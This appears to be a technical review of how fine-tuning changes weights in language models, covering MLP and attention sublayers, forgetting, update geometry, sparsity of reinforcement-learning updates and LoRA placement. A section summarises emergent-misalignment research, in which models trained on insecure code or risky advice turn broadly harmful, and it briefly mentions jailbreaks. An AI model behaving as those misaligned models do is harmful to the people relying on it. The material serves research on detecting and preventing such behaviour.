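
| Change made by fine-tuning | What the MLP writes for the caption |
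|---|---|
| None | (−0.2, 3.9) |
| Column d_1 becomes (2, 2) | (3.7, 3.9) |
| Feature 2's gate value becomes 4, for counting questions only | (−0.2, 3.9) |
| Feature 2's gate value becomes 4, for every photo | (11.8, 3.9) |

Changing the column raises "two" almost to the level of "bed" on captions, because feature 1 is active there too. Changing the gate can leave captions unaffected, but only if the gate learns to distinguish counting questions from other requests. If it doesn't, the damage is worse than from changing the column, even though the down projection is unchanged.

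### Five new skills, one after another

Zhu and colleagues did most of their experiments on LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal model that answers questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small projector converts them to the width of the residual stream, and a language model with about 7 billion parameters processes them together with the text.

They trained the model on five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photos and telling the time from a clock face. They used each skill's examples once, 107,910 in total, and did not return to earlier skills. They repeated this with three different orders and averaged the results.

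"Learning" in the table below is the gain on each skill immediately after training on it, averaged over the five skills. The held-out change is the change in average score on eight benchmarks after the whole sequence. These benchmarks test other abilities, such as understanding charts, documents and science diagrams. The last column is the improvement on the five skills by the end of the sequence, including the effect of any forgetting. The original model averaged 43.9% on the five skills and 76.4% on the held-out benchmarks. All changes are in percentage points.

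| Part trained | Learning | Held-out change | Five skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 | +9.2 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 | −0.5 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 | +13.0 |
| Attention (all four matrices) | +24.9 | −0.6 | +23.1 |
| Attention without its output projection | +14.9 | +0.2 | +14.5 |
| MLP (all three matrices) | +31.1 | −15.7 | +15.5 |
| MLP gate and up projections | +30.5 | −2.1 | +27.1 |

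Training only attention achieved about four-fifths of the learning that came from training the whole language model, with almost no forgetting. Training only the gate and up projections improved the new skills more but caused slightly more forgetting. In this model, the gate and up projections have 3.8 billion weights, compared with 0.8 billion in attention. Training both together brought no consistent benefit.

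The gate-and-up result is more convincing because it confirmed a prediction. Zhu and colleagues say they first noticed that training attention caused little forgetting, then read the work on keys and values. They hypothesised that the whole language model, when trained, partly learns a shortcut of making the kind of answer the new task requires more likely. The down projection most directly affects which tokens the model is likely to output, so they predicted that freezing it would reduce forgetting, and it did.

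The amount of forgetting also depended on the skill. In separate runs that each started from the original model and trained only the MLPs on one skill, scores on the held-out benchmarks fell by 4.0 points after training on counting and by 3.1 after training on clock reading. Training on bird identification improved that skill by 36.4 points without lowering the held-out scores, so learning a lot doesn't have to cause forgetting. However, the bird questions were multiple choice and asked for a single letter. Several of the held-out benchmarks are also multiple choice, so a habit of answering with a letter may have done little harm there.

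### Measuring the bias towards numbers

To test the idea of a shortcut, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly counting practice pushed the model towards number words where they didn't belong. They chose 38 number tokens, such as "7", "three" and "Twenty", and had the model caption 100 images. At each position in a caption, they recorded the probability of the likeliest number token. They then averaged over positions and images:

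number bias = average of max over v in C of p(v | image, caption so far)

C is the set of number tokens. This probe uses the model's own output probabilities, so unlike the linear probes described earlier, it needs no training.

All the methods improved the model's counting. The number bias rose sharply when the experimenters trained the whole language model or all of the MLP, and stayed close to its original level when they trained attention. Across training checkpoints and methods, the rank correlation between number bias and forgetting was 0.84. After MLP training, for example, the model captioned one picture "There are 2 photos in the photo." It could still recognise objects but answered a request for a description as if it were a counting question.

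The correlation alone is modest evidence, because the checkpoints come from a few training runs in which bias and forgetting both tend to grow over time. Something else that grows during training could cause the forgetting.

In the full-model run, the held-out average fell from 76% to 63% after training on counting, then rose to 74% after training on medical images. The medical questions are unlikely to have retaught the model how to read charts and documents. The experimenters also tracked the number bias through the same stages in the language-model and MLP runs, and it fell as held-out performance recovered. Most of the lost ability must therefore still have been in the weights. The recovery was incomplete, perhaps because medical training introduced its own bias.

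Zhu and colleagues also limited the change in output directly. They used Learning without Forgetting, an older method that adds a penalty when the model's predictions on the new training examples move away from those it made before the current task. With this penalty, they trained all three MLP matrices and still largely avoided the forgetting. This supports the view that a shift in the output causes much of the damage, and shows that freezing the down projection is only one way to prevent it. The penalty requires running a second copy of the model, which cut training speed from 1.44 to 0.81 examples per second.

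### Why writing to the stream is not the whole explanation

Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that "unconstrained write-back" to the residual stream drives much of the forgetting. If this were true of writing in general, training the attention output projection should be harmful too, because it also writes to the stream. The table allows a direct comparison of what happens when each writing matrix joins the reading matrices of its own sublayer in training:

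| Writing matrix added to training | Extra learning | Extra forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| MLP down | +0.6 | 13.6 |
| Attention output | +10.0 | 0.8 |

Adding the down projection produced almost no learning and a great deal of forgetting. Adding the attention output projection produced much more learning and little forgetting, so freezing it too, just because it is also a writing matrix, would lose 10 points of learning to prevent less than one point of forgetting.

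Size may explain some of the difference, since this model has 1.9 billion weights in its down projections and 0.36 billion in its attention output projections. Their different inputs may also matter. A column of the down projection adds the same vector whenever its feature is active, whatever the rest of the text contains. The attention output projection receives content collected from other positions, so the effect of changing it may depend more on the image and the question. This second explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

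Freezing the down projection also doesn't limit what the MLP can write. In this model the projection has 18,944 columns and the stream has only 3,584 dimensions, so some combination of the columns can almost certainly produce any vector in the stream, including one that favours numbers. The last row of the worked example shows how this could happen. Freezing the projection probably makes the model less likely to learn the shortcut, but cannot rule it out.

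Zhu and colleagues do not report training the down projection alone, or freezing the gate or up projection instead, so it is hard to be sure that the down projection is special. If freezing either of those other matrices prevented as much forgetting, the benefit would come from training less of the MLP.

Forgetting also seems to depend on which parts are trained together. Training attention alone lowered held-out scores by 0.6 points and training the MLP alone lowered them by 15.7, but training the whole language model lowered them by 23.3, so training attention is not always harmless. Training attention with only the gate and up projections changed the scores little, which again suggests that the down projection is involved.

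Zhu and colleagues compared what each sublayer wrote before and after training, and multiplied the difference by the unembedding matrix to see its effect on the token scores. In later layers, the MLP's output often changed more than twice as much as attention's, and the last four or five layers accounted for most of the total change. They report this pattern across the training methods, including one that trained only attention and kept the MLP weights frozen. The measurement therefore shows where the changed output enters the stream, but not which weights caused the change.

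They then trained only some of the 28 layers. Training the first 23, including their down projections, taught the model about as much as training all the layers and avoided much of the forgetting. Training only the last five taught it little and caused little forgetting. Forgetting was worst when the late layers were trained along with the earlier ones, which do most of the learning.

### The weaker separation in other models

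Zhu and colleagues repeated the main comparison on two other multimodal models, using one order of the skills. LLaVA-NeXT uses Llama 3 8B as its language model, and Qwen2.5-VL uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Part trained | LLaVA-NeXT: learning | LLaVA-NeXT: held-out | Qwen2.5-VL: learning | Qwen2.5-VL: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +36.2 | −35.9 | +16.8 | −24.6 |
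| Attention | +28.3 | −7.7 | +16.1 | +0.6 |
| MLP | +34.9 | −16.3 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
| Gate and up only | +28.0 | −8.7 | +16.8 | −4.6 |

The results for Qwen2.5-VL resemble those for LLaVA-OneVision. Freezing the down projection reduced learning by 0.9 points and reduced the drop on the held-out benchmarks by 6.3 points.

On LLaVA-NeXT, training only gate and up reduced learning by 6.9 points and forgetting by 7.6, a much less attractive tradeoff. Training the whole MLP also improved the five skills more by the end of the sequence, by 26.6 points compared with 20.9 for gate and up alone. Even training attention lowered scores on the held-out benchmarks by 7.7 points. Attention and gate-and-up training were still the safest of the options that taught the model much, but neither prevented forgetting.

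Neither of these comparisons includes attention without its output projection, so the evidence for the difference between the two writing matrices comes only from LLaVA-OneVision. All three models answer questions about images, often in a few words, and text-only models that write long answers may behave differently.

### The gate projection in emotion models

The experiments on forgetting suggest that a model can learn most of a new skill without changing its down projections. *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence on where learning can happen, using models fine-tuned to recognise emotions from speech, faces, text and body movements.

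Comparing 13 such models with their base versions, they found that the MLP matrices had generally changed more than the attention matrices, though this could be because the MLP matrices are larger. But in one model they also measured the average and median change per weight, and the gate projection had changed most by both measures. The pattern was different in DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, where the attention output projection changed a lot, as Shao and Wu had found.

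They then ran two kinds of experiment on AffectGPT, an emotion model built on Qwen2.5. In one, they trained a LoRA update for one type of matrix at a time, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly the same. In the other, they trained all seven types together, then removed one type's update or reversed its sign. The scores are averages over eight emotion and sentiment datasets, and the model with all seven updates intact scored 76.3.

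| Matrix | Trained alone | Removed after joint training | Reversed after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 63.1 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
| Key | 66.7 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Value | 63.6 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Attention output | 66.0 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| Gate | 73.7 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| Up | 72.5 | 69.0 | 67.0 |
| Down | 73.4 | 69.0 | 68.4 |

The three MLP matrices did about equally well when each was trained alone, but after joint training, the model depended most on the gate update. This was even clearer in another emotion model, OneEmo, where removing the gate update lowered performance by 5.5 points and removing the up or down update lowered it by 0.5 points or less. The gate update also recovered the most performance when Zhang and colleagues copied each matrix's learned update into the base model on its own.

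The two experiments give different results because removal shows how joint training happened to distribute what was learned across the matrices, not how well each matrix can learn by itself. At early checkpoints in AffectGPT's training, the three MLP updates recovered similar amounts of performance, but at later checkpoints the gate update recovered the most. Gate updates also had the largest average effect in Ward and colleagues' jointly trained reasoning model.

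Based on the removal and transfer results, Zhang and colleagues tried training only the gate projection. On three emotion models, this kept 96.2% to 98.0% of the score from training all seven matrices, with a fifth to a quarter as many trainable weights. On AffectGPT, training only the down projection kept 96.2%, compared with 96.6% for the gate, so the result is less specific to the gate than it first appears. The percentages include what the base model could already do, so they overstate how much of the improvement was kept. Outside emotion tasks, training the gate alone kept only 79.7% of the score on mathematics and 74.0% on instruction following.

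The study measures learning but not forgetting, so it can't show whether training the gate is less likely to disturb other abilities. Its results weaken any general rule that one MLP matrix is the right place to fine-tune, because training the gate alone was nearly enough for recognising emotions but clearly not enough for mathematics.

### Adding one direction through one down projection

A very small change to a down projection can also alter what a model does. A rank-1 LoRA update consists of two vectors, a and b. With h for the MLP's hidden features and s for the scaling constant, the layer's output becomes:

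m = W_down h + s (a · h) b

In terms of keys and values, this adds one new memory to the layer. The vector a determines when and how strongly the memory is active, and b is the vector it writes.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used updates of this kind to study whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. They trained a model to choose risky gambles, then asked whether it preferred risk or safety, a question not included in its training. They did the same for writing insecure code and for a game in which the model tries to make someone say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

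| Trained behaviour | Model | Layer | Rank-1 update to one down projection | Larger updates to all matrices and layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles | Gemma 2 9B | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6 | 85% | 82% |
| Secret word "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 66% | 72% |
| Secret word "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 56% | 68% |

Updating one down projection produced most of the effect. However, this result comes from the best layers for each task. The experiment also didn't test a rank-1 update to any other matrix, so a reading matrix or the attention output projection might have worked equally well.

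Bozoukov and colleagues also replaced the update with a constant vector added to the stream, which worked about as well. The update therefore seems to act much like a fixed shift in one direction, whatever the text is about, and such a shift could disturb unrelated tasks. The effects stayed fairly separate here, since the directions for risky gambles and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and a vector learned for one task had little effect on the other.

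Other fine-tuning has much wider effects. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful material begins to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original case, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then suggested violence as a way to make quick money. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. They tested the model on eight harmless questions that were not in the training data.

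Like the forgetting after counting practice, the misalignment seemed easy to reverse. About 40 examples of sound financial advice appeared to be enough. But Rao and colleagues later found that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and that most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. Superficial features of the training answers can affect both apparent damage and apparent recovery.

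Emergent misalignment does not come from the MLP alone. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained LoRA updates on both attention and the MLPs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using three kinds of harmful advice. As each trained model generated answers, they replaced the outputs of five attention heads with those the same heads would have produced in the original model.

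| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the selected heads did better than all ten random sets for every model. Much of the misaligned behaviour passed through a few heads, although the changes could have begun in earlier MLPs.

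The directions that training can use in the residual stream may matter more than which matrix writes to them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, which prevented broad misalignment. Removing a random set of the same size left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to an untouched model was enough to make it misaligned.

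Interventions of this kind can backfire, though. When Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a model away from a misaligned direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*).

Their experiments also show that results from small adapters may not carry over to full fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Training on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment under full fine-tuning, so the outcome depended on the data as well as the method. A rank-1 update must use one direction for everything it learns, while full fine-tuning can make separate changes for separate situations. A broad change in behaviour from one small update is therefore weak evidence that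 training the whole matrix would have the same effect.

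## Weight updates: where they point and what they add to the residual stream

Shao and Wu's distances measure how far each matrix moved during reasoning training, but not in which direction. If a matrix moves a long way in directions that are rarely present in the residual stream, the model will behave almost as before. A much smaller change can affect every token if it acts on something that is always present in the stream.

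### How a gradient gets its directions

Take a single matrix W that turns an input a into an output y = Wa. Training supplies an upstream gradient δ, a vector that gives how much the model's error would change with each entry of y. Since y_i = Σ_j W_ij a_j, a small change in the weight W_ij affects only y_i, at the rate a_j. The chain rule then gives:

∂error/∂W_ij = δ_i a_j

The grid of all these products is the outer product δaᵀ, and a batch adds one such grid per token:

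gradient of W = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ

Every row of δaᵀ is a multiple of a, and every column is a multiple of δ. Suppose a batch has two tokens. The first has a = (3, 1) and δ = (0.5, −1), and the second has a = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 1). With a semicolon between rows, the gradient is:

(1.5, 0.5; −3, −1) + (4, 0; 4, 0) = (5.5, 0.5; 1, −1)

The first entry accounts for 96% of the squared size of the two inputs, and the first column accounts for 96% of the gradient's. The two percentages won't always be this close, because contributions from different tokens can cancel, as −3 and 4 nearly do here.

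The residual stream enters this product on different sides for reading and writing matrices. For the query matrix, a is the normalised stream, so the gradient's rows are combinations of vectors already in the stream. For the MLP down projection, a is the list of hidden features, and the stream enters through δ, which measures how the error would change if the stream changed. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) therefore predicts that updates to reading matrices follow the activations, which are the same for any training objective applied to the same model and text. Updates to writing matrices should follow the upstream gradients, which depend on the objective and on how far training has gone.

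### Where alignment updates point

To test the prediction, Ruscio and Thompson subtracted each original matrix from its fine-tuned version and measured how much of the difference, ΔW, lies in a chosen set of k directions. Let Π be the matrix that keeps a vector's component along those directions and removes the rest, and let ‖·‖² be the sum of squared entries, or energy. The share f is:

f = ‖ΔW Π‖² / ‖ΔW‖² for a matrix that reads from the stream

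f = ‖Π ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖² for a matrix that writes to it

An update with no preferred direction would have a share of about k/d, where d is the width of the stream. Dividing by this gives the relative subspace fraction:

relative subspace fraction = f / (k/d)

With 50 directions and a width of 4,096, k/d is 1.2%. A value of 2 therefore means that the chosen directions hold 2.4% of the update's energy, twice the share expected for random directions, and the other 97.6% is outside them.

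Ruscio and Thompson used two main reference sets of 50 directions. The main input directions are those along which a layer's input activations vary most on Wikipedia text. The prediction directions are those that the unembedding amplifies most. Ruscio and Thompson count only the query and key matrices as direct reads. The value, gate and up matrices also take the residual stream as input, but they are classed as internal reads because their output returns to the stream only through a writing matrix.

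The comparison covers 14 publicly released chat models and the seven base models they were built from, in the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Some of the chat models learned by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and others learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The table gives the average relative subspace fraction. The middle row covers only 12 of the comparisons.

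| Matrices | Main input directions | Prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value, gate and up | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Attention output and MLP down | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Random update | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The query and key updates favoured the main input directions over the prediction directions in all 14 comparisons, with values from 1.22 to 3.14. The comparisons are not independent, because several share a base model and some of the preference-trained models started from a supervised model that is also on the list, but the pattern held for each of the seven base models. OLMo 2 7B scored 1.71 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.70 after both stages, although the preference stage alone scored 2.67, so supervised fine-tuning apparently dominates the total change.

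The updates to the writing matrices were hardly closer to the prediction directions than random updates would be. They could still change the model's predictions, because the thousands of directions outside the unembedding's top 50 also affect its output. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that training the down projection can make number words more likely.

### The same pattern under three objectives

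If the activations set the direction of query and key updates, the pattern should appear whatever the model is learning. Ruscio and Thompson first looked at the last part of ordinary pretraining in Pythia-410M, a small open model, between steps 128,000 and 143,000. The updates had an average value of 3.30 in the main input directions, with 5.04 for the query matrix and 1.57 for the key matrix.

They then ran three short training branches from the same starting points, with the same optimiser, batch size and number of steps. One continued on Wikipedia text, one used supervised fine-tuning, and one used DPO, a common form of preference training. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

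| Branch | Query and key: input | Query and key: prediction | Writing: input | Writing: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 6.91 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| Supervised | 3.52 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.42 |

All three branches show the pattern, so it isn't specific to alignment. The differences between them are harder to interpret, because the first branch was trained on the same kind of text that defined the input directions, which probably raised its score, and the DPO branch barely learned to prefer the better answers.

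The updates followed the activations less closely than the derivation might suggest. In six of the released chat models, measured at one layer each, the main input directions held 43% to 61% of the activations' energy but only 1.6% to 4.0% of the update's. The branches helped explain the gap. In the Wikipedia branch, the raw query and key gradients had a value of 10.0, in line with the activations, but the optimiser's steps had a value of 5.9. In the other two branches, the value fell from 7.6 to 3.1.

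The optimiser was Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so step sizes differ much less than gradients do. Cancellation between tokens was not the cause, because although it removed more than 90% of the total size of the tokens' contributions, it did so about equally inside and outside the main input directions. The direction of an update therefore depends partly on the optimiser, which is another reason not to assume it shows where a skill is located.

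The writing matrices developed differently during pretraining. Ruscio and Thompson followed Pythia-410M through pretraining and compared the 50 strongest directions of the upstream gradients with the prediction directions. The overlap peaked at about five times the chance level at step 1,000. The writing matrices' alignment with the prediction directions also peaked then, at 2.52, and fell to 1.30 by the end. Later in training, the gradients reaching these matrices were still strongly patterned but pointed mostly in other directions.

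Ruscio and Thompson conclude that how far updates to the writing matrices point in the prediction directions depends more on the stage of training than on the objective. But in their own results, E5-Mistral-7B, a fine-tuned search model, scored 1.71 in those directions, well above any of the chat models, so a late objective can still push the writing matrices that way.

### Which matrices can carry a change

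The measurements so far describe where training puts its changes when every matrix is free to move. Ruscio and Thompson also tested which matrices an engineer could use to change the model. They first edited the writing matrices directly, without any training. They took the rows of the unembedding for a set of target words, such as capitals and chemical elements, and averaged them into a single direction u. Then they removed half of what every attention output and down projection writes along u:

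W ← W − 0.5 u (uᵀW)

ThinkEdit made the same kind of edit to a few attention heads. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiments, the edit lowered the log-probability of the target words by 3.0 and 3.4 in two base models, dividing their probability by about 20 and 31. In six of eight chat models, the drop was 1.9 to 2.8. The edit had almost no effect on OLMo 2 7B after DPO, and they could not explain why.

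On Pythia-410M, u splits into a part inside the prediction directions and a part outside them. Editing along the inside part lowered the targets' log-probability by 3.0 to 3.6, but it also doubled or tripled perplexity on other text. Editing along the outside part lowered the log-probability by only 1.3 to 1.5, but without measurably raising that perplexity. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect.

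In the other test, they trained LoRA updates on one group of matrices at a time, setting the ranks so that each group had the same number of trainable parameters. They then measured how much the error fell on held-out supervised examples.

| Matrices trained | Reduction in error | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 0.205 | +0.4% to +0.5% |
| Value and MLP input | 0.250 | −0.5% to −0.6% |
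| Attention output and MLP down | 0.244 | −0.3% |
| All of these | 0.248 | −0.5% |

Training only the query and key matrices worked worst, though it still achieved 83% of the full gain. Training any of the other groups alone worked about as well as training all of them together. If the pattern in the updates showed which matrices are able to learn, the query and key matrices should have done best. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the geometry of an update shows where training places its changes, not which matrices can carry them. The test supports this for supervised error, but it used only two seeds and didn't benchmark behaviour. Other abilities might be harder to teach through a single group.

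### Why reinforcement learning seems to change so few weights

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, counting preference training such as DPO as reinforcement learning. It found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

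In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined matrix by matrix, nearly all matrices had a similar share of changed weights, except the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), however, reports that most updates fall in the intermediate layers. The updates were also nearly full-rank, which is possible for a sparse change because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with non-zero entries all along its diagonal has full rank even if the other 99.98% of its entries are zero. A sparse update is therefore not the same as the low-rank update that LoRA makes.

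Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, freezing the weights that hadn't changed in the first run. For one reinforcement learning method, the new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original, and 90.5% of its weights matched the original's. This shows that training didn't need to update the frozen weights. But finding those weights required a full training run, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to choose in advance which weights to train.

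Much of the apparent sparsity in weight updates comes from how computers store numbers. Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that a weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses a typical learning rate of 0.000003, which is also about the size of one Adam step. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, or 26 such steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which small steps add up, but the 16-bit copy the model runs on stays the same until the total crosses the threshold. At each step, about 99% of the 16-bit values did not change, even though about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient.

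*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured changes to both the 32-bit and bfloat16 copies of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter model. In one run, an average step changed 99.5% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% of the bfloat16 ones. With an 8-bit format, it changed 0.07%. More than 94% of the model's weight matrices and vectors still had at least one changed entry at each step, so the sparsity gives no reason to skip whole matrices.

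The same weights tend to change in separate runs, which rounding alone doesn't explain. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and different reinforcement learning methods. For pairs of runs, it divided the number of layer 13 weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. The average was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

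The changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the attention output projection. These rows and columns correspond to entries of the vectors inside a head, so the changes seem to be concentrated in certain head dimensions more than in certain directions in the residual stream.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this pattern has three causes. Reinforcement learning takes small steps that keep the model close to its previous behaviour, the structure of the pretrained weights steers those steps away from the strongest directions in each matrix, and rounding hides the smallest changes. To test the second explanation, they rotated or reordered the attention weights in two layers of another model without changing what the model computes. In those layers, the overlap between the updates and those from a normal run fell to chance level.

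They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But rotating a matrix also changes the number in each position, so the overlap might have fallen even if training had made an equivalent change to the model. The test does show that two models with identical behaviour can have different sets of changed weights. A list of changed weights is therefore poor evidence about which parts perform a skill.

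A second experiment supports the steering account better. Zhu and colleagues trained only the weights that were small or lay outside the strongest directions, about 70% of the total. The model's behaviour stayed close to that of a model with all its weights trained, and its final accuracy was comparable. Training only the half of the weights most aligned with the strongest directions gave the worst results.

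Sparsity also depends on the training data and is not unique to reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. Preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. A model needs little adjustment to produce text to which it already assigns high probability. Earlier training seems to matter less for how the changes are distributed. *PRISM* (2026) measured the share of weights in each type of matrix that changed by more than 1%. An extra stage of training before reinforcement learning altered these shares by at most 1.8 percentage points.

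### What an update adds on a given prompt

A weight update's effect on the residual stream depends on the inputs to the updated matrix. For a writing matrix with input h, the update directly adds ΔW h. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0, 10) and (0, 0). The update adds (0, 0) when the input is (1, 0) and (10, 0) when the input is (0, 1), so the norm of ΔW alone does not determine how much it adds.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* applies this idea to the matrices that write to the residual stream in Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning with LoRA. On activations from the opening of an answer, each update wrote along very few directions, with an effective number of 1.62 for the down projections and 1.56 for the attention output projections. In later layers, these additions favoured line breaks and words such as "Okay". This fits the earlier finding that much of the benefit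 of training came from how the model starts its answer, though the calculation leaves out everything that later layers do.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, extend the comparison to whole layers. Their method runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt and feeds its residual stream at each layer into both the fine-tuned layer and the original one. With F_tuned and F_pre for what the two versions would add to the stream:

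pretrained part: P(l) = F_pre(r(l−1))

fine-tuning part: T(l) = F_tuned(r(l−1)) − F_pre(r(l−1))

r(l) = r(l−1) + P(l) + T(l)

The split is exact for any kind of fine-tuning that keeps the architecture. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, compares the totals over all layers at the last token, where |·| is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries:

TuCo = |Σ T(l)| / ( |Σ P(l)| + |Σ T(l)| )

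TuCo can detect changes that a comparison of final outputs would miss. Suppose the stream starts at (1, 0), the original layer 1 adds (3, 0), and layer 2 cancels any value in the second entry. The result is (4, 0). Fine-tuning makes layer 1 add (3, 2) but doesn't change layer 2, which now adds (0, −2), so the result is still (4, 0). The pretrained parts sum to (3, −2) and the fine-tuning parts to (0, 2), so TuCo is 2/7, or 29%.

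The example also shows two limits of TuCo. The pretrained part includes layer 2's response to the fine-tuned layer 1, so it isn't what the original model would have done. If fine-tuning had taught layer 2 to do the cancelling, the two fine-tuning parts would have summed to zero and TuCo would have missed both.

To check that the fine-tuning part matters for behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer. In Llama 2 13B, a factor of 1.25 raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. TuCo also tended to be higher for chat messages than for web text, as expected. In eight of the nine models, a randomly chosen chat message had at least an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen web passage.

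Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, generally lowered TuCo. Successful ones had lower values than other prompts in most of the models tested. But that comparison mixed attacked prompts with ordinary ones, so part of the difference may come from the unusual text of the attacks. A norm of the weight change is the same for every prompt, so it can't capture these differences.

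The same split could help identify which component's weights caused a change. Zhu, Gong and colleagues could not do this by comparing sublayer outputs. Nuti and colleagues apply their split to whole layers, but an experimenter could apply it to each sublayer. A frozen MLP would then have a fine-tuning part of exactly zero, because both versions of the MLP would have the same weights and receive the same input.

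## Adapter placement: attention, MLP or both

Fine-tuning with LoRA requires choosing which matrices get an adapter, the trainable pair A and B. The usual choice has moved from two attention matrices in 2021 to every matrix in the layer, and some recent results suggest that the MLP matrices alone are enough. When Ruscio and Thompson compared adapters of equal size, only those on the query and key matrices learned noticeably less than the others. Other researchers have found bigger differences, but many of their comparisons gave one placement more parameters or a better-suited learning rate.

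### From two attention matrices to all seven

The original LoRA paper compared placements only within attention. Each option had 18 million trainable parameters on GPT-3, so adapting more matrices meant using a lower rank. Accuracy on WikiSQL was 70.4% for the query matrix alone at rank 8, 71.4% for query and key at rank 4, and 73.7% for query and value at rank 4. The paper favoured query and value, which became a common default. But adapting all four attention matrices at rank 2 matched that result on WikiSQL and did slightly better on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (91.7% against 91.3%).

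A higher rank did not make up for a poor choice of matrix. Adapting the query matrix alone at rank 64 gave 70.0% accuracy on WikiSQL, while adapting the query and value matrices at rank 1 gave 73.4% with a thirty-second of the trainable parameters.

Adapting only the query and value matrices still works well compared with other attention placements in some settings. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) compares this placement with adapters of the same total size on all four attention matrices. Adapting only query and value did significantly better in two of eight comparisons and about as well in the other six.

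None of this compares attention with the MLP. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a way to train adapters on a model stored in 4-bit precision, reports that adapters on only the query and value matrices could not match full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. Matching it required adapters on every matrix in each layer. Changing the rank made no difference, so the gain probably came from covering more matrices, not just from having more trainable parameters.

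### Equal rank does not mean equal size

An adapter of rank r on a matrix with k inputs and d outputs has r(k + d) parameters. For the 8B model whose dimensions appear in the first table of this report, each layer has:

attention: r [ (4,096 + 4,096) + 2 × (4,096 + 1,024) + (4,096 + 4,096) ] = 26,624r

MLP: r × 3 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 55,296r

At the same rank, the MLP adapters therefore have 2.08 times as many parameters as the attention adapters. To match the parameter count of rank-16 MLP adapters, attention adapters need a rank of about 33.

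"Attention-only" can also refer to different sets of matrices. Adapting query and value takes 13,312r parameters per layer, while adapting query, key and value takes 18,432r. In a comparison at the same rank, MLP adapters have more than four times as many parameters as query-and-value adapters.

### Attention falls behind at equal size

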